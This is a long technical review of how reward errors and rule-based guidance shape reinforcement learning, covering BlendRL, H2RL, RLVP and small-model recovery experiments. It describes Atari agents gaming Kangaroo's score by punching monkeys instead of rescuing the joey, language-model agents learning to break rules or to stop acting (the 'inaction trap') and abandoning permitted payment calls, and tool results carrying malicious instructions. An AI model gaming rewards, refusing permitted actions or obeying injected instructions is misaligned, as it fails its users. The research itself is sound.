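### Which reward errors harm a policy gradient

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analysed how reward errors affect policy gradients and found that some are harmless and others even help. Their theory covers a single decision with a softmax policy. In the simplest case, the raw score of each action changes at the rate

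$$\pi(a)\,A(a)$$

where A is the advantage. An action that the policy rarely takes therefore gains slowly, even if it is very good.

Suppose the best action earns 1 and has probability 0.01, a mediocre action earns 0.8 and has probability 0.30, and the others earn −1. The average reward is −0.44, so the first two actions have advantages of 1.44 and 1.24. Each action's score rises at a rate equal to its advantage times its probability. These rates are 0.014 and 0.372, so the mediocre action's score rises 26 times as fast. Once the mediocre action dominates, the average reward approaches 0.8 and learning almost stops. Shang and colleagues prove that learning can stall for arbitrarily long if the best action is rare enough at the start.

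Their classification follows from this dynamic:

| Error in the reward | Usual effect |
|---|---|
| A bad action earns more than the best one | harmful, because the agent learns the wrong action |
| A bad but common action earns a middling reward | harmful, because the agent can stall on it |
| A wrong reward stays below the policy's initial average | benign, unless it belongs to the best action |
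| The policy almost never takes the wrongly rewarded action | benign |
| A mediocre but common action earns too little | beneficial, because the agent does not stall on it |

A bonus for a false sub-goal can cause the stalling error. In the coffee-and-mail task, an agent rewarded for reaching the office without the mail may learn to do only that, especially if it rarely completes the whole delivery. Correct potential-based shaping cannot cause this error in a single decision, because it changes the reward of every action by the same amount. Over many steps, the shaping can still mislead the agent until the value function learns to cancel it.

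Shang and colleagues tested partial rewards by training a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to follow two instructions at once. One version of the reward gave 0.5 for each instruction followed, and the other gave 1 only for following both. When the model initially followed one instruction much more often than the other, partial rewards could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the all-or-nothing reward let it learn both. When the model initially followed the two about equally often, both rewards tended to work well. In some unequal cases, however, only the partial rewards worked.

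The theory is also only a rough guide to which reward functions will work. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models and tried to use each reward model's errors to predict how much the language models improved. Their predictions were usually better when they ignored errors that were unlikely to do harm according to their theory, but the correlation stayed below 0.4.

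Their analysis shows why preserving the optimum is not enough. In the numerical example, when the mediocre action's reward is 0.8, the agent can fail to reach the best action within the training budget. Lowering that reward to −1 leaves the best action unchanged, but the mediocre action's score now falls slightly from the start while the best action's score rises, so the agent moves directly toward the best action.

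## H2RL: training with logic first and removing it later

In the Atari game Kangaroo, the player is a mother kangaroo who must climb ladders to reach her captive joey on the top floor while monkeys attack her. PPO agents tend to stay at the bottom and punch monkeys for points, stalling on a mediocre action as theory predicts. H2RL (Hybrid Hierarchical RL, March 2026) uses logical rules to steer an agent away from this habit early in training, then removes the rules. It combines rules with a network much as BlendRL does, an earlier system that keeps the rules in the policy.

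### BlendRL's learned gate

Shindo, Delfosse and colleagues (2024), in *BlendRL*, combined two complete policies. A neural policy reads the screen image, and a logic policy reads a list of objects and their positions. In Kangaroo, the logic policy climbs if the player is on a ladder and otherwise walks toward a ladder on the same floor. A gate sets the neural policy's share β in each state:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \beta\,\pi_{neural}(a \mid s) + (1-\beta)\,\pi_{logic}(a \mid s)$$

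The gate has its own rules, which favour the network when a monkey or coconut is close and the logic when nothing is around. PPO trains the network, the gate and the rule weights together.

Because the gate mixes probabilities, the network cannot cancel a wrong rule by itself. Suppose β is 0.2 and the logic policy gives a wrong action a probability of 0.9. The agent then takes that action at least 72% of the time, whatever probability the network assigns to it. Only changing the gate or the rule weights can lower this minimum.

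The formula also scales the network's update for each action taken by the network's share of that action's total probability. If the network gives the logic's most probable action a probability of 0.2, it contributes 0.04 of a total of 0.76, so it learns from that action at about 5% of the normal rate. If the logic gives another action only 0.02 and the network gives it 0.2, the network's share is 71%. The network therefore learns mainly from actions that the logic makes unlikely. This helps it discover alternatives to a bad rule, but it learns good rules slowly.

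BlendRL gives the gate a small entropy bonus for keeping both policies in use. The bonus would not protect a bad rule for long if the gate could choose β freely in each state. With the published coefficient of 0.01, if following the logic were worse by 0.05 on the scale of PPO's advantages, the best balance would give the logic a share of less than 1%. A gate made of rules has less freedom because it can distinguish states only by the conditions in its rules. If the logic is right on one floor and wrong on another, a gate that checks only for nearby enemies can't tell the two floors apart.

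A neural gate did worse than a logic gate, although it could in principle make finer distinctions. Over ten random seeds, agents with a logic gate averaged returns of 186 in Kangaroo and 40 in Seaquest, a submarine game, compared with 92 and 18 for agents with a neural gate. The neural gate also relied more heavily on one of the two policies.

### What BlendRL's tests of imperfect rules measured

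GPT-4o writes BlendRL's rules from a prompt containing plain-English instructions and five sound example rules from a different game. When Shindo and colleagues replaced these examples with three poor ones, such as a rule to go right when an enemy is close, GPT-4o still wrote the intended rules in all ten trials for each of three games. With only one poor example, it succeeded in nine trials for Kangaroo, nine for Donkey Kong and one for Seaquest. With no examples it never succeeded, often because it got the format wrong.

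No BlendRL agent trained on bad rules in this test, so it does not show that the agents recover from them. The instructions still described the right action for each situation, so GPT-4o needed the examples mainly to learn how to write a rule.

The researchers deliberately left three actions out of the instructions: punching monkeys in Kangaroo, shooting enemies in Seaquest and jumping over barrels in Donkey Kong. BlendRL still scored 12,619 in Kangaroo and 4,204 in Seaquest, compared with 790 and 837 for PPO, so the network can fill important gaps in the rules.

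The other experiment simulated faulty grounding by hiding each object from the trained agents with a probability between 10% and 50%. Performance dropped substantially. If a nearby enemy is hidden, the gate may favour the logic policy just when the agent needs to dodge. The agents had no chance to adapt because objects were hidden only after training.

A successor system, *GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026), learns part of the grounding. It trains small networks to learn from reward what relations such as "left of" mean in each game. In Kangaroo, "left of the ladder" is useful only if the player is on the same floor as the ladder, while in Seaquest "left of the diver" applies at any depth. Reward alone might lead an agent to swap "left" and "right", so an extra loss pulls each meaning toward a generic definition written by a language model. The weight of this loss can fall during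 training, which lets experience correct the definition. In simplified games, GRAIL matched or beat agents with hand-made definitions. In the full games, there was a trade-off between earning reward and completing the goal.

### How H2RL trains and then removes the logic

H2RL's rules choose among skills instead of single moves, which avoids the problem of translating "climb" into a joystick direction. Training has four steps:

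1. PPO trains a separate network for each skill, in a modified game with its own reward. The "ascend" skill in Kangaroo earns 20 points for reaching certain positions, in a version without coconuts.
2. A logic manager uses rules to choose among the finished skills. In Donkey Kong, it climbs when nothing is near, jumps when a barrel is close and uses the hammer if there is one on the level.
3. A gate mixes the manager's actions with those of a new neural policy, and PPO trains the mixture.
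4. The designers remove the logic, and the neural policy continues training alone in the ordinary game.

The modifications also guard against unwanted habits. For example, while the kangaroo learns to fight, the game moves her to a random position after each monkey she defeats, so she can't settle in a corner.

Once the logic is removed, a wrong rule no longer directly affects the agent's actions, as in H-PPO-Product after its schedule ends. But the network may be poorly prepared to act alone. If H2RL mixes probabilities as BlendRL does, the network has learned least in the states where the logic was in control, and the last step has to make up for this.

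H2RL's published settings train each skill for 40 million steps, the same number as each full agent. Kangaroo has five skills, so preparing them would take 200 million steps before the manager makes its first choice. The results therefore show what an agent can eventually learn but give little evidence about sample efficiency.

### Higher floors and lower scores

The table compares H2RL with plain PPO and several partial versions. The numbers after ± give the spread of the results.

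| Agent | Kangaroo score | Reaches third floor | Seaquest score | Donkey Kong score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 14,592 ± 491 | 0% | 3,247 ± 881 | 4,536 ± 296 |
| PPO that also sees the object list | 14,247 ± 1,085 | 0% | 1,848 ± 34 | 4,268 ± 249 |
| Neural manager | 10,601 ± 914 | 0% | 1,906 ± 628 | 418 ± 139 |
| Logic manager alone | 2,238 ± 2,140 | 30% | 1,281 ± 963 | 905 ± 1,335 |
| Mixture of logic and network | 5,351 ± 4,132 | 60% | 2,812 ± 1,477 | 33,657 ± 14,578 |
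| Network after further training | 131,842 ± 1,221 | climbs consistently | 4,759 ± 1,004 | 216,793 ± 125,655 |

In Kangaroo, PPO never reached the second floor, and the small spread in its results shows that every run ended in much the same way. Giving it the object list made no difference, so missing symbolic information was not the cause of its failure. A neural manager didn't help either. The logic manager reached the third floor in 30% of runs, and the mixture did so in 60%.

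At the end of pretraining with the rules, the mixture scored about a third as much as PPO, and its results varied widely. After the logic was removed, the network scored about nine times as much as PPO. A researcher who compared scores only at the end of pretraining would have concluded that the rules were harmful.

H2RL's lead over BlendRL is weak evidence that its method is better, because the two papers report very different scores for the same methods. In H2RL's Kangaroo experiments, BlendRL scored 1,482, compared with 12,619 in the BlendRL paper, and PPO scored 14,592, compared with 790. The BlendRL paper used a modified version of Kangaroo that removed falling coconuts, repeated the first level and randomised the starting position. But it did not modify Seaquest, and BlendRL's score there still fell from 4,204 to 117 in H2RL's experiments, so something else in the training or evaluation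 must also differ.

### Why score and intended behaviour come apart

Kangaroo gives reward for actions other than rescuing the joey. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) uses the game as an example of an ill-defined reward, because agents learn to fight monkeys on the bottom floor. According to *HackAtari* (2024), a collection of modified Atari games, fighting monkeys leads to scores 4.5 times as high as pursuing the goal in the manual.

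H2RL's final result complicates this explanation. If the further-trained network climbs and still earns nine times PPO's score, then staying in the corner is a poor way to collect points as well as to rescue the joey. PPO's failure would then be partly due to poor exploration and foresight.

Discounting makes the corner more attractive than its undiscounted score would. At H2RL's discount factor of 0.99, one point every 50 steps forever is worth about 1.5 points now. A single reward of 100 points that takes 500 steps to reach is worth about 0.7. The agent would therefore prefer the steady points, even though they add only 10 to the score over those 500 steps. Atari training code also commonly cuts every positive reward to 1, which would make a punch count as much as reaching the joey.

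Other remedies change the task. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* adds a reward based on the distance to the joey, and in *HackAtari* agents learned to reach the joey in a version without monkeys. H2RL changes the rewards only while it trains the skills, and its last stage uses the ordinary game. That stage gives no extra reward for the intended behaviour, so if the network found a place on a higher floor where punching monkeys earned more points, PPO would reinforce that too.

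### Seaquest and its rules

In Seaquest, the player must rescue divers, shoot enemies and surface before the oxygen runs out. Pretraining brought no clear gain here. The mixture scored slightly less than PPO. The further-trained network averaged about 1,500 points more than PPO, but the spreads overlap. H2RL's designers suggest that the rules or skills for this game may be suboptimal.

The published rules give some support to this explanation. Three of them, slightly shortened, are:

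```
get_air      ← oxygen_low, collected_at_least_one_diver, not_below_enemy
wait_in_lane ← below_enemy, not_same_depth_diver
shoot_enemy  ← same_depth_enemy, same_depth_diver, not_full_divers
```

Suppose the submarine has a diver on board, its oxygen is low and an enemy is overhead. The first rule doesn't apply because of the enemy. If there is no diver at the same depth, the second rule calls for waiting. The waiting skill has learned to avoid moving up or down because each such move carried a 10-point penalty in training. A short wait is sensible, but if more enemies keep arriving, the submarine can run out of oxygen while following its rules.

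The rules also leave a gap when the only enemy around is at the submarine's depth and the only visible diver is at another depth. The third rule doesn't apply, and neither does the rule for fetching a diver, because it requires that no enemy be at the same depth. The manager therefore has no suggestion.

The gate makes both problems worse because its rules favour the logic whenever oxygen is low or a diver is visible, which includes both situations. BlendRL's gate for Seaquest instead favours the network when an enemy or missile is close. Nobody has published a run of H2RL with these rules repaired, so it is unknown how much of the fault lies in the rules and whether the skills also contribute.

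### Recovery from weak rules

H2RL provides good evidence that an agent can learn to outperform the weak logic manager that guides its training. In Donkey Kong, the logic manager alone scored a fifth as much as PPO, but the mixture scored seven times as much as PPO, and the network after further training scored nearly 48 times as much. In a version of Kangaroo with continuous joystick movements, the logic manager scored 557, PPO scored 1,785, and H2RL scored 84,665, though with a spread of 49,767.

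A low score does not mean that the rules were wrong, because the manager could choose the right skill and still lose if the skill was clumsy or no rule covered some danger. In Kangaroo and Donkey Kong, the rules mostly guided the agent usefully toward the top of the screen. This led it to states it would hardly ever have reached by chance, and PPO could then improve the details of its play. A rule that led away from those states would not help in this way.

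The H2RL experiments did not introduce controlled errors into the rules. The paper acknowledges that badly designed rules could make an agent follow flawed paths that are hard to override in later training. PPO's behaviour in Kangaroo makes this plausible. The agent stays in the corner, even though no rule keeps it there, because leaving earns reward only after a long sequence of actions that it rarely completes. A network that learned an equally stable bad behaviour from the rules could keep it after the rules were removed.

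As with H-PPO, a direct test would need deliberately false rules, such as one that chooses "fight" where "ascend" is right. It should also include a mixture that trains for just as long but keeps its logic, because the existing comparisons do not separate the benefit of removing the logic from the benefit of longer training.

### Keeping the rules, or withdrawing them on evidence

In *Interpretable Meta-Policies for Neural Decision Making*, Emunds, Blüml and colleagues (2026) present NEXUS, which also uses rules to choose among neural skills but keeps the rules after training so that people can see why the agent switches skills. The researchers measured progress toward the goals in the game manuals separately from the score. NEXUS agents climbed farther than PPO agents in Kangaroo, and they scored higher and rescued more divers in Seaquest.

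An agent that keeps its rules also keeps any mistakes in them. One version of NEXUS follows fixed rules that training cannot change. In another, a learned value function chooses only among the skills that the rules allow, so the rules act as a hard mask on skills. Unlike a masked action, an excluded skill still learns from the experience that other skills generate, so it may already be trained when someone corrects the rule. Emunds and colleagues rely on users to check the rules and adjust their thresholds and priorities.

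In *Vision-Language-Action Jump-Starting for Reinforcement Learning Robotic Agents*, Moroncelli, Zanetti and colleagues (2026) instead guided PPO early in training with a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements, then removed the model permanently once rewards had clearly improved. The model succeeded in only about 40% of attempts on its own, but the guided agents averaged 78% success within a fixed number of steps, compared with 34% for plain PPO. Removing guidance when rewards improve would be less reliable in Kangaroo, because an agent that learned to punch monkeys would earn more reward and lose its guidance before it learned to climb.

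## RLVP: penalising rule violations in language-model agents

RLVP, a training method for language-model agents that appeared in July 2026, mainly uses rules that forbid actions, whereas most of the rules discussed so far recommend them. Language-model agents work on a task by writing text and calling tools, for example to edit a file or place a phone call. A program checks each step against rules such as "do not issue a call before its precondition is met", and the agent receives a small penalty for each violation. The main reward still depends only on the outcome.

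RLVP argues that software can detect a bad step far more reliably than it can confirm progress. It also notes that breaking a rule often makes success more likely, as when an agent keeps phoning someone who doesn't answer. An agent rewarded only for outcomes will then learn to break the rule.

RLVP puts its rules in the reward, whereas H-PPO-SymLoss puts them in the training loss. RLVP's penalty for breaking a rule is not potential-based, so it can change which policy is best. That is intended when the rule is right, but it also means the agent is not guaranteed to recover when the rule is wrong.

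### Scoring attempts against their group

PPO compares each action with a learned forecast of the return. Language-model agents now mostly train with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) or one of its variants, which need no forecast. The agent attempts the same task several times, and each attempt's advantage is its reward relative to the group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma}$$

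Here R̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains that every token of an attempt receives the same advantage. The variant Dr. GRPO omits the division by σ, and DAPO discards groups in which all attempts earn the same reward.

The advantages in a group always add up to zero, so *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that raising one attempt's advantage pushes others down. If every attempt fails and earns zero, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing. A penalty changes this, because failed attempts usually differ in how many rules they broke. Suppose four attempts fail and each violation costs 0.1:

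| Violations | Reward | Reward minus average | Divided by σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.15 | +1.34 |
| 1 | −0.1 | +0.05 | +0.45 |
| 2 | −0.2 | −0.05 | −0.45 |
| 3 | −0.3 | −0.15 | −1.34 |

The last column would be the same if the penalty for each violation were 0.001. *Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) derives the general result that, when the main rewards in a group are equal, the division cancels the size of any small extra reward. *Learning When to Think* (2026) avoids the problem by subtracting the average without dividing. However, when *GDPO* (2026) tested this on a small tool-calling model with two rewards, the model never learned the required output format, while one trained with ordinary GRPO produced it 76% of the time.

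### The inaction trap

An attempt may have no violations because the agent was careful or because it made no calls at all. The group comparison cannot distinguish the two, so the attempt that did least can receive the largest advantage. If this happens across many groups, the agent learns to do nothing, which the RLVP paper calls the inaction trap.

The demonstration used theorem proving in Lean, a language in which a program checks every proof step. A 30-billion-parameter model received a penalty for each erroneous step and no other reward. Its success rate collapsed to about zero in all three runs. Adding a credit for good steps prevented this collapse in one run, which reached perfect success, but not in the other two. Models that received credits without penalties did not collapse in any run.

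A reward for success makes inaction less attractive. If the attempt with three violations had succeeded and earned 1, the rewards would be 0, −0.1, −0.2 and 0.7. The successful attempt would then have an advantage of +0.6 before division, and the inactive one −0.1.

But the trap can also appear in training that rewards success. *CARE-PO* (2026) trained agents with OTC-PO, an earlier method for reducing tool use. The largest agent's tool use fell to 0.01 calls per attempt after 300 training steps, though the two smaller agents did not collapse. In *RLNVR* (2025), several penalties together outweighed the positive rewards, and the model began echoing its prompt until the researchers cut the penalties by 60–75%. *PrivacyAlign* (2026) added a penalty for very short responses, because near-empty tool calls leak no private data but do nothing useful.

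An agent that stops acting can even score higher than it did before training. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026) trained an airline-service agent to prefer conversations that followed the rules. In one training stage, the agent stopped changing reservations, with no changes in 60 test conversations. It still succeeded in 31.7% of them, compared with 21.7% for the untrained model and 40.0% before that stage.

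### Four design rules

RLVP's designers give four conditions for a useful penalty:

1. A program can verify the violation, and the rule concerns how the agent works, not whether it succeeds.
2. The penalty accompanies the outcome reward and never replaces it.
3. Each penalty comes with a credit for the corresponding compliant action, such as checking a customer's identity before opening the account.
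4. The agent can reach the compliant behaviour, and the check targets a concrete action that is hard to fake.

The credit matters because a penalty discourages one action without specifying its replacement. In an ablation, removing the credit made learning slower and less stable. The credit also depends on the fourth condition, since training can only reinforce actions that the agent tries. Training therefore starts with a few scripted demonstrations of compliant behaviour. Once the agent follows the rules consistently, the penalties and credits fade.

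RLVP attaches each penalty or credit to the tokens of the step that earned it, and scales these separately from the outcome reward. In a family of file-editing tasks, learning took twice as many attempts when they were added to one overall reward instead.

In the clearest test of the demonstrations, the agent had to read an access-control file and request permission before writing to a protected file. Otherwise the write appeared to succeed but changed nothing. The untrained model never read the access-control file, even with the rule in its prompt. No method that relied on rewards alone ever succeeded, even with RLVP's own credits. With a single demonstration, the agent succeeded on every new example.

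### What the experiments found

The combined method performed best where following the rules also helped with the task. On a chain of file operations, 65% of updates under outcome-only training came from groups in which every attempt failed in the same way, leaving the agent nothing to learn from. DAPO reduced this to 54% but needed 5.6 times as many attempts. RLVP's penalties and credits reduced it to 8% without extra attempts.

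In theorem proving, the designers gave a credit for each step that reduced the number of goals left to prove. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with this credit reached 90% success after an average of 4.4 training rounds, compared with 7.0 for outcome-only training. Each average comes from five runs, excluding one outcome-only run that broke down. An earlier single run had shown a larger speed-up, but the result reversed when the designers repeated it.

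The results for penalties on harder tasks are less conclusive:

| Task | Comparison with outcome-only training |
|---|---|
| System administration, 4-billion-parameter model | about six times fewer violations, equal success |
| Software repair, 8-billion-parameter model | more tests and edits, fewer repeated errors, but no bugs fixed by either agent |
| Airline customer service, 4-billion-parameter model | final reward of 0.35 with rules based on airline policy, 0.50 without rules |

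RLVP's designers acknowledge that their strongest reduction of harm on a real task came where agents rarely succeeded, so equal success there is weak evidence that the penalty does not impair performance. In software repair, RLVP directly rewarded the agent for running tests and making edits, which explains part of the increase in those actions. The fall in penalised behaviour is better evidence of the penalty's effect, because the credits did not reward avoiding that behaviour.

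Airline service also shows that a reasonable rule can do damage. The designers first tried general rules of good practice, such as confirming before a risky call, but the agent stopped making those calls within a few rounds of training. Rules taken from the airline's own procedures avoided this collapse, but on average they did not beat the outcome reward alone, because the hard part was working out which permitted change the customer wanted.

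### When the rule forbids a needed action

None of RLVP's experiments includes a false rule that forbids an action the task requires. The general airline rules come close, but the agent could have obeyed them and still made the calls.

Another experiment came close to testing wrong rules by replacing the rule checker with the agent's own judgement of its steps. This critic caught every violation, but about 6% of its alarms were false. Over three runs, agents trained on its judgements never completed the task and kept breaking the rules, while those trained with the exact rule averaged 0.38 violations and 33% success. The RLVP paper attributes the failure to the false alarms, because a critic that stayed fixed during training failed in the same way. That rules out changes in the critic as the cause, but adding 6% false alarms to the exact rule would be a more direct test. The 33% success rate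 also has a standard deviation of 47 points, which is what one perfect run and two complete failures would produce.

The effect of a false rule therefore has to be calculated. Suppose a task requires one forbidden call, each such call carries a penalty of 0.1, and success gives a reward of 1. If the agent completes the task with probability p after making the call, the call changes its average reward by p − 0.1. A beginner that succeeds 5% of the time gets more reward by avoiding the call, although a skilled agent would gain from making it. If the agent also receives a credit of 0.1 for the "compliant" alternative, p must exceed 0.2 for the call to be worthwhile, so the same credit that helps an agent learn a correct rule makes a false one harder to overcome.

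With a large enough penalty, even an agent that always succeeds when it breaks a rule has no incentive to break it. *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026) subtracts 1 from the reward of any attempt that violates a constraint. If success earns 1, an attempt that needed the forbidden call to succeed earns a total of 0, no more than doing nothing.

Scaling within groups changes the balance again. The table covers groups of four attempts, two of which make the forbidden call, and adds up the advantages of those two to give the total push toward or away from the call. The last column assumes that the program scales outcomes and penalties separately and adds them with equal weight.

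| Calls that lead to success | Without dividing by σ | Dividing by σ | Scaled separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | −0.10 | −2.00 | −2.00 |
| one | +0.40 | +0.98 | −0.85 |
| both | +0.90 | +2.00 | 0 |

One group with a single success offsets four groups with none if the division is left out, but only about half of one such group if it is kept. With separate scaling, a call that always leads to success only breaks even, however small the nominal penalty. RLVP scales its two signals separately, so an agent's chance of overruling a false rule depends on the weight the designer gives the penalty after scaling. With a low weight, the reward for success could outweigh the penalty.

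Success must also occur before it can outweigh anything. *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) considers a task that needs H correct actions in a row, each with probability ε. A group of K attempts contains at least one success with probability

$$q = 1 - (1 - \varepsilon^H)^K$$

With five actions at probability 0.5 and groups of eight, q is 22%, so the first success takes 4.5 groups on average. If a penalty has reduced one of the five actions to a probability of 0.05, the average wait is about 40 groups. Both figures assume that the policy stays fixed. In practice the wait would grow, because the outcome reward has no effect in groups without a success, while the penalty keeps making the forbidden call rarer. The figures also cover only the first success, and the agent may need more to learn the action.

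RLVP's fading schedule may not help either. It removes the penalty once the agent complies, but if the rule is false, the agent has by then stopped making the necessary call. Every attempt then fails without a violation, so all the rewards are equal and the agent learns nothing. Learning also stalled completely in the protected-file task, although there the model had never tried the necessary action. A demonstration that includes the forbidden call could restart learning, but RLVP generates its demonstrations from the rules, so a false rule would produce the wrong ones.

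### A checker that refused legitimate calls

Yu's main experiment gives some direct evidence. The agent worked with bank accounts, travel bookings and office files, and some tool results contained malicious instructions. A program derived from a written security policy flagged forbidden calls. Yu paired the agent's own attempts and trained it to prefer a successful attempt without violations to one that ended in a flagged call. This uses the same kind of rule, though the training is not group-based. Attempts with violations fell from 37.2% to 10.3%, and successful attacks from 12.4% to 0.5%.

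Of 71 successful training attempts that the checker flagged, 26 were flagged wrongly, only for the action the user had requested. These 26 included every successful use of the bank's payment tool. None was used as a bad example, because a training pair also required a compliant success on the same task, and those tasks had none. The errors therefore only removed good examples. Even so, the agent's permitted payments on new tasks fell from 24.4 to 2.2 per 100 attempts after training.

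The agent also stopped creating calendar events in the travel tasks, and its success rate on tasks that required one fell from 64.3% to zero. The training attempts had included 25 legitimate uses of this tool, so good examples do not always prevent an agent from abandoning a tool. Limiting the number of bad examples per tool did not restore the ability.

A false rule matters less when it is one of many. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) rewarded an agent for the weighted share of rules it satisfied. This score determined half of the total reward, and the answer determined a quarter. In one of their example tasks, the rules' weights add up to 46.5, so breaking a false rule of weight 1 would lower the reward by about 0.01, while a right answer raises it by 0.225 compared with a wrong one. Accuracy on new types of task rose by 38 percentage points, but they derived their rules from correct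 solutions, so the experiment did not test the effect of false rules.

Penalties can also depend on what successful attempts needed. *Learning When Not to Act* (2026) measures excessive tool use against the fewest calls in any correct attempt at the same task. Applied to rule violations, this approach would remove the penalty for a forbidden call once every successful attempt so far had contained it, even if the call was a harmful shortcut.

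The designer may not need to write rules for preconditions. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) penalises any step that returns an observation the agent has already seen in that attempt. If all failed calls return the same error message and change nothing, this penalty discourages calls with unmet preconditions without depriving the agent of information. But it would also penalise an agent that had good reason to check twice whether a slow process had finished.

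Before training, Yu recommends running the rules over the untrained agent's attempts and looking for successful attempts that the rules flag. Each one points to either a real shortcut or a faulty rule, and a person can tell which. This check takes little effort and would have found the 26 legitimate attempts, but it cannot find a faulty rule on tasks where the untrained agent never succeeds.

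## Small language models whose learned rule stops working

Training itself, like Yu's check, depends on early successes. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) at the University of Deusto measured how many it needs. They trained small language models on puzzles in which a familiar rule sometimes stops working, then tested whether the models would stop using the rule after reinforcement learning.

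The models learned their rule from data, whereas an H-PPO agent is given its rules as logic. The models were also trained with GRPO, which scores each attempt against others in its group, rather than PPO. Still, this is the most tightly controlled test of recovery from a wrong prior so far, because the researchers set how often each model tried the alternative and could calculate the best action exactly.

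### A key that may no longer fit

In each game, one to three obstacles block the exit of a room. Two tools lie beside each obstacle. For a locked chest, one is the key and the other might be a hammer. Normally the key opens the chest 80% of the time and the hammer never does. In 5% of cases the lock has changed, so the key never works and the hammer always does. Every failure produces the same message, "nothing", so the agent can't tell from the message whether it was unlucky or the lock has changed.

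It can work out the odds, however. A normal lock resists the key k times in a row with probability 0.2ᵏ, and a changed lock always does. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the lock has changed after k failures is

$$\pi(k) = \frac{0.05}{0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.2^k}$$

If the agent has only one more try, the hammer wins with probability π and the key with probability 0.8(1 − π). Switching to the hammer is therefore better once π exceeds 0.8/1.8, or about 0.44.

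| Failures with the key | Probability that the lock has changed | Key wins on the next try | Hammer wins on the next try |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 76% | 5% |
| 1 | 21% | 63% | 21% |
| 2 | 57% | 35% | 57% |
| 3 | 87% | 11% | 87% |

The agent should try the key twice and then switch.

The models learned to play from 9 million written games produced by a programmed "Bayesian player", about half a billion words in total with a vocabulary of 108. This player uses the game's odds to calculate the probability that the lock has changed, then switches tools with that probability. After two failures it switches 57% of the time, although always switching would be better. On a last try, its strategy wins 47% of the time, compared with 57% for always switching.

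The games contained 39 rules that pair an obstacle with its usual tool, and nine of them were test rules. Most of the models had 10.7 million parameters, which is tiny for a language model. In the reinforcement learning phase, a model received a reward of 1 if it left the room within a limit of four to seven steps and 0 otherwise. A model needed four steps to pick up both tools, use one and leave, so the limits allowed zero to three failures.

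### Training can sharpen either habit

The models hedged like the Bayesian player before reinforcement learning, but afterwards they chose firmly in whichever direction the reward favoured. A model that already switched fairly often after two failures learned to do so reliably.

To make switching rare, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues replaced most of the Bayesian player's games with those of a "late player", which switches only after a fourth failure, too late to earn any reward. Across seven settings, the share of decisions made after two failures that were switches ranged from 1 in 23 at the mildest to 1 in 23,000 at the most extreme.

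When switching was rare enough, reinforcement learning strengthened the old habit instead, probably because most rewarded attempts stayed with the key. The lock is normal on 95% of problems, so trying the key again often works. The other 5% rarely weaken the habit, because staying with the key always fails there and the model learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails.

The decline can begin even in runs that have a fair chance of recovering. In one set of experiments, when the model saw each training problem only once, the chance of a winning switch on new problems fell to 70% of its starting value over the first 100 training steps.

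In *F-GRPO*, Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026) describe a similar effect in language models that learn mathematics. If a group contains both right and wrong answers but misses a rare kind of right answer, the update can make that kind rarer while the model's overall success rate rises. Suppose a model answers correctly half the time, and 1% of its answers are of the rare correct kind. By their formula, 49% of groups of two would change the model without containing the rare answer, compared with 92% of groups of eight and 8% of groups of 256. Groups of two often do no harm because both answers earn the same reward and no update follows.

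### All nine rules or none

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues did 210 training runs across the seven levels of rarity, with groups of 4, 16 or 64 attempts. They counted a rule as learned if the model's probability of switching after two or three failures rose by more than 5 percentage points and the rise was statistically reliable. The model learned all nine rules in 53 runs, none in 138, and some in only 19.

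They suggest that the rules share a mechanism. Each rule pairs an obstacle with a usual tool and offers another rule's tool as the alternative, so succeeding with the hammer on a chest may also strengthen switching tools at every other obstacle. They did not look inside the models to check this.

The split makes single experiments unreliable. Near the threshold, two runs with identical settings can end at opposite extremes, and someone who saw only one of them would draw a false conclusion about whether the method works.

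### Counting the groups that contain a success

One number, which the researchers can calculate before training, predicts which runs succeed. It is the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switches after two or three failures and then wins. If a single attempt at problem i does this with probability q_i, and each group contains N attempts, the count is

$$D = \sum_i \left[1 - (1 - q_i)^N\right]$$

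with one term for each group. The researchers say that a run "takes off" if the model learns more than half of the nine rules. The curve they fitted to 400 runs can be written as

$$P(\text{take-off}) \approx 1 - \exp\left[-\left(\frac{D}{45.4}\right)^{1.5}\right]$$

About 35 successful groups give even odds. With 10 the chance is one in ten, and with 80 it is nine in ten.

A standard run had 102,400 attempts, in 6,400 groups of 16. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of a winning switch, a group contains at least one with probability 1 − 0.999¹⁶, or about 1.6%. The run can then expect about 102 such groups, and it recovers with a probability of about 97%. For a model that tries the right action a quarter as often, the expected number of groups falls to about 26 and the probability of recovery to about 35%.

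This example treats all problems alike, but in the puzzle a switch can win only where the lock has changed, so an average of 0.1% means 2% on one problem in twenty. The successes then fall within 320 groups. Because some groups contain several, the number of groups with a success drops from 102 to 88, and the probability drops to about 93%.

The clustering is also why group size matters when the total number of attempts is fixed. The following figures come from the same formulas, with a 2% chance of a winning switch on each changed lock.

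| Attempts per group | Groups | Groups with a changed lock | Expected successful groups | Chance of take-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25,600 | 1,280 | 99 | 96% |
| 16 | 6,400 | 320 | 88 | 93% |
| 64 | 1,600 | 80 | 58 | 76% |
| 256 | 400 | 20 | 20 | 25% |

With 256 attempts per group, nearly every changed-lock group contains a success, but there are only 20 such groups. If the number of groups were fixed, rather than the total number of attempts, larger groups would help because each would be more likely to include the rare action, but the run would use more attempts.

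### Repeating problems and restarting runs

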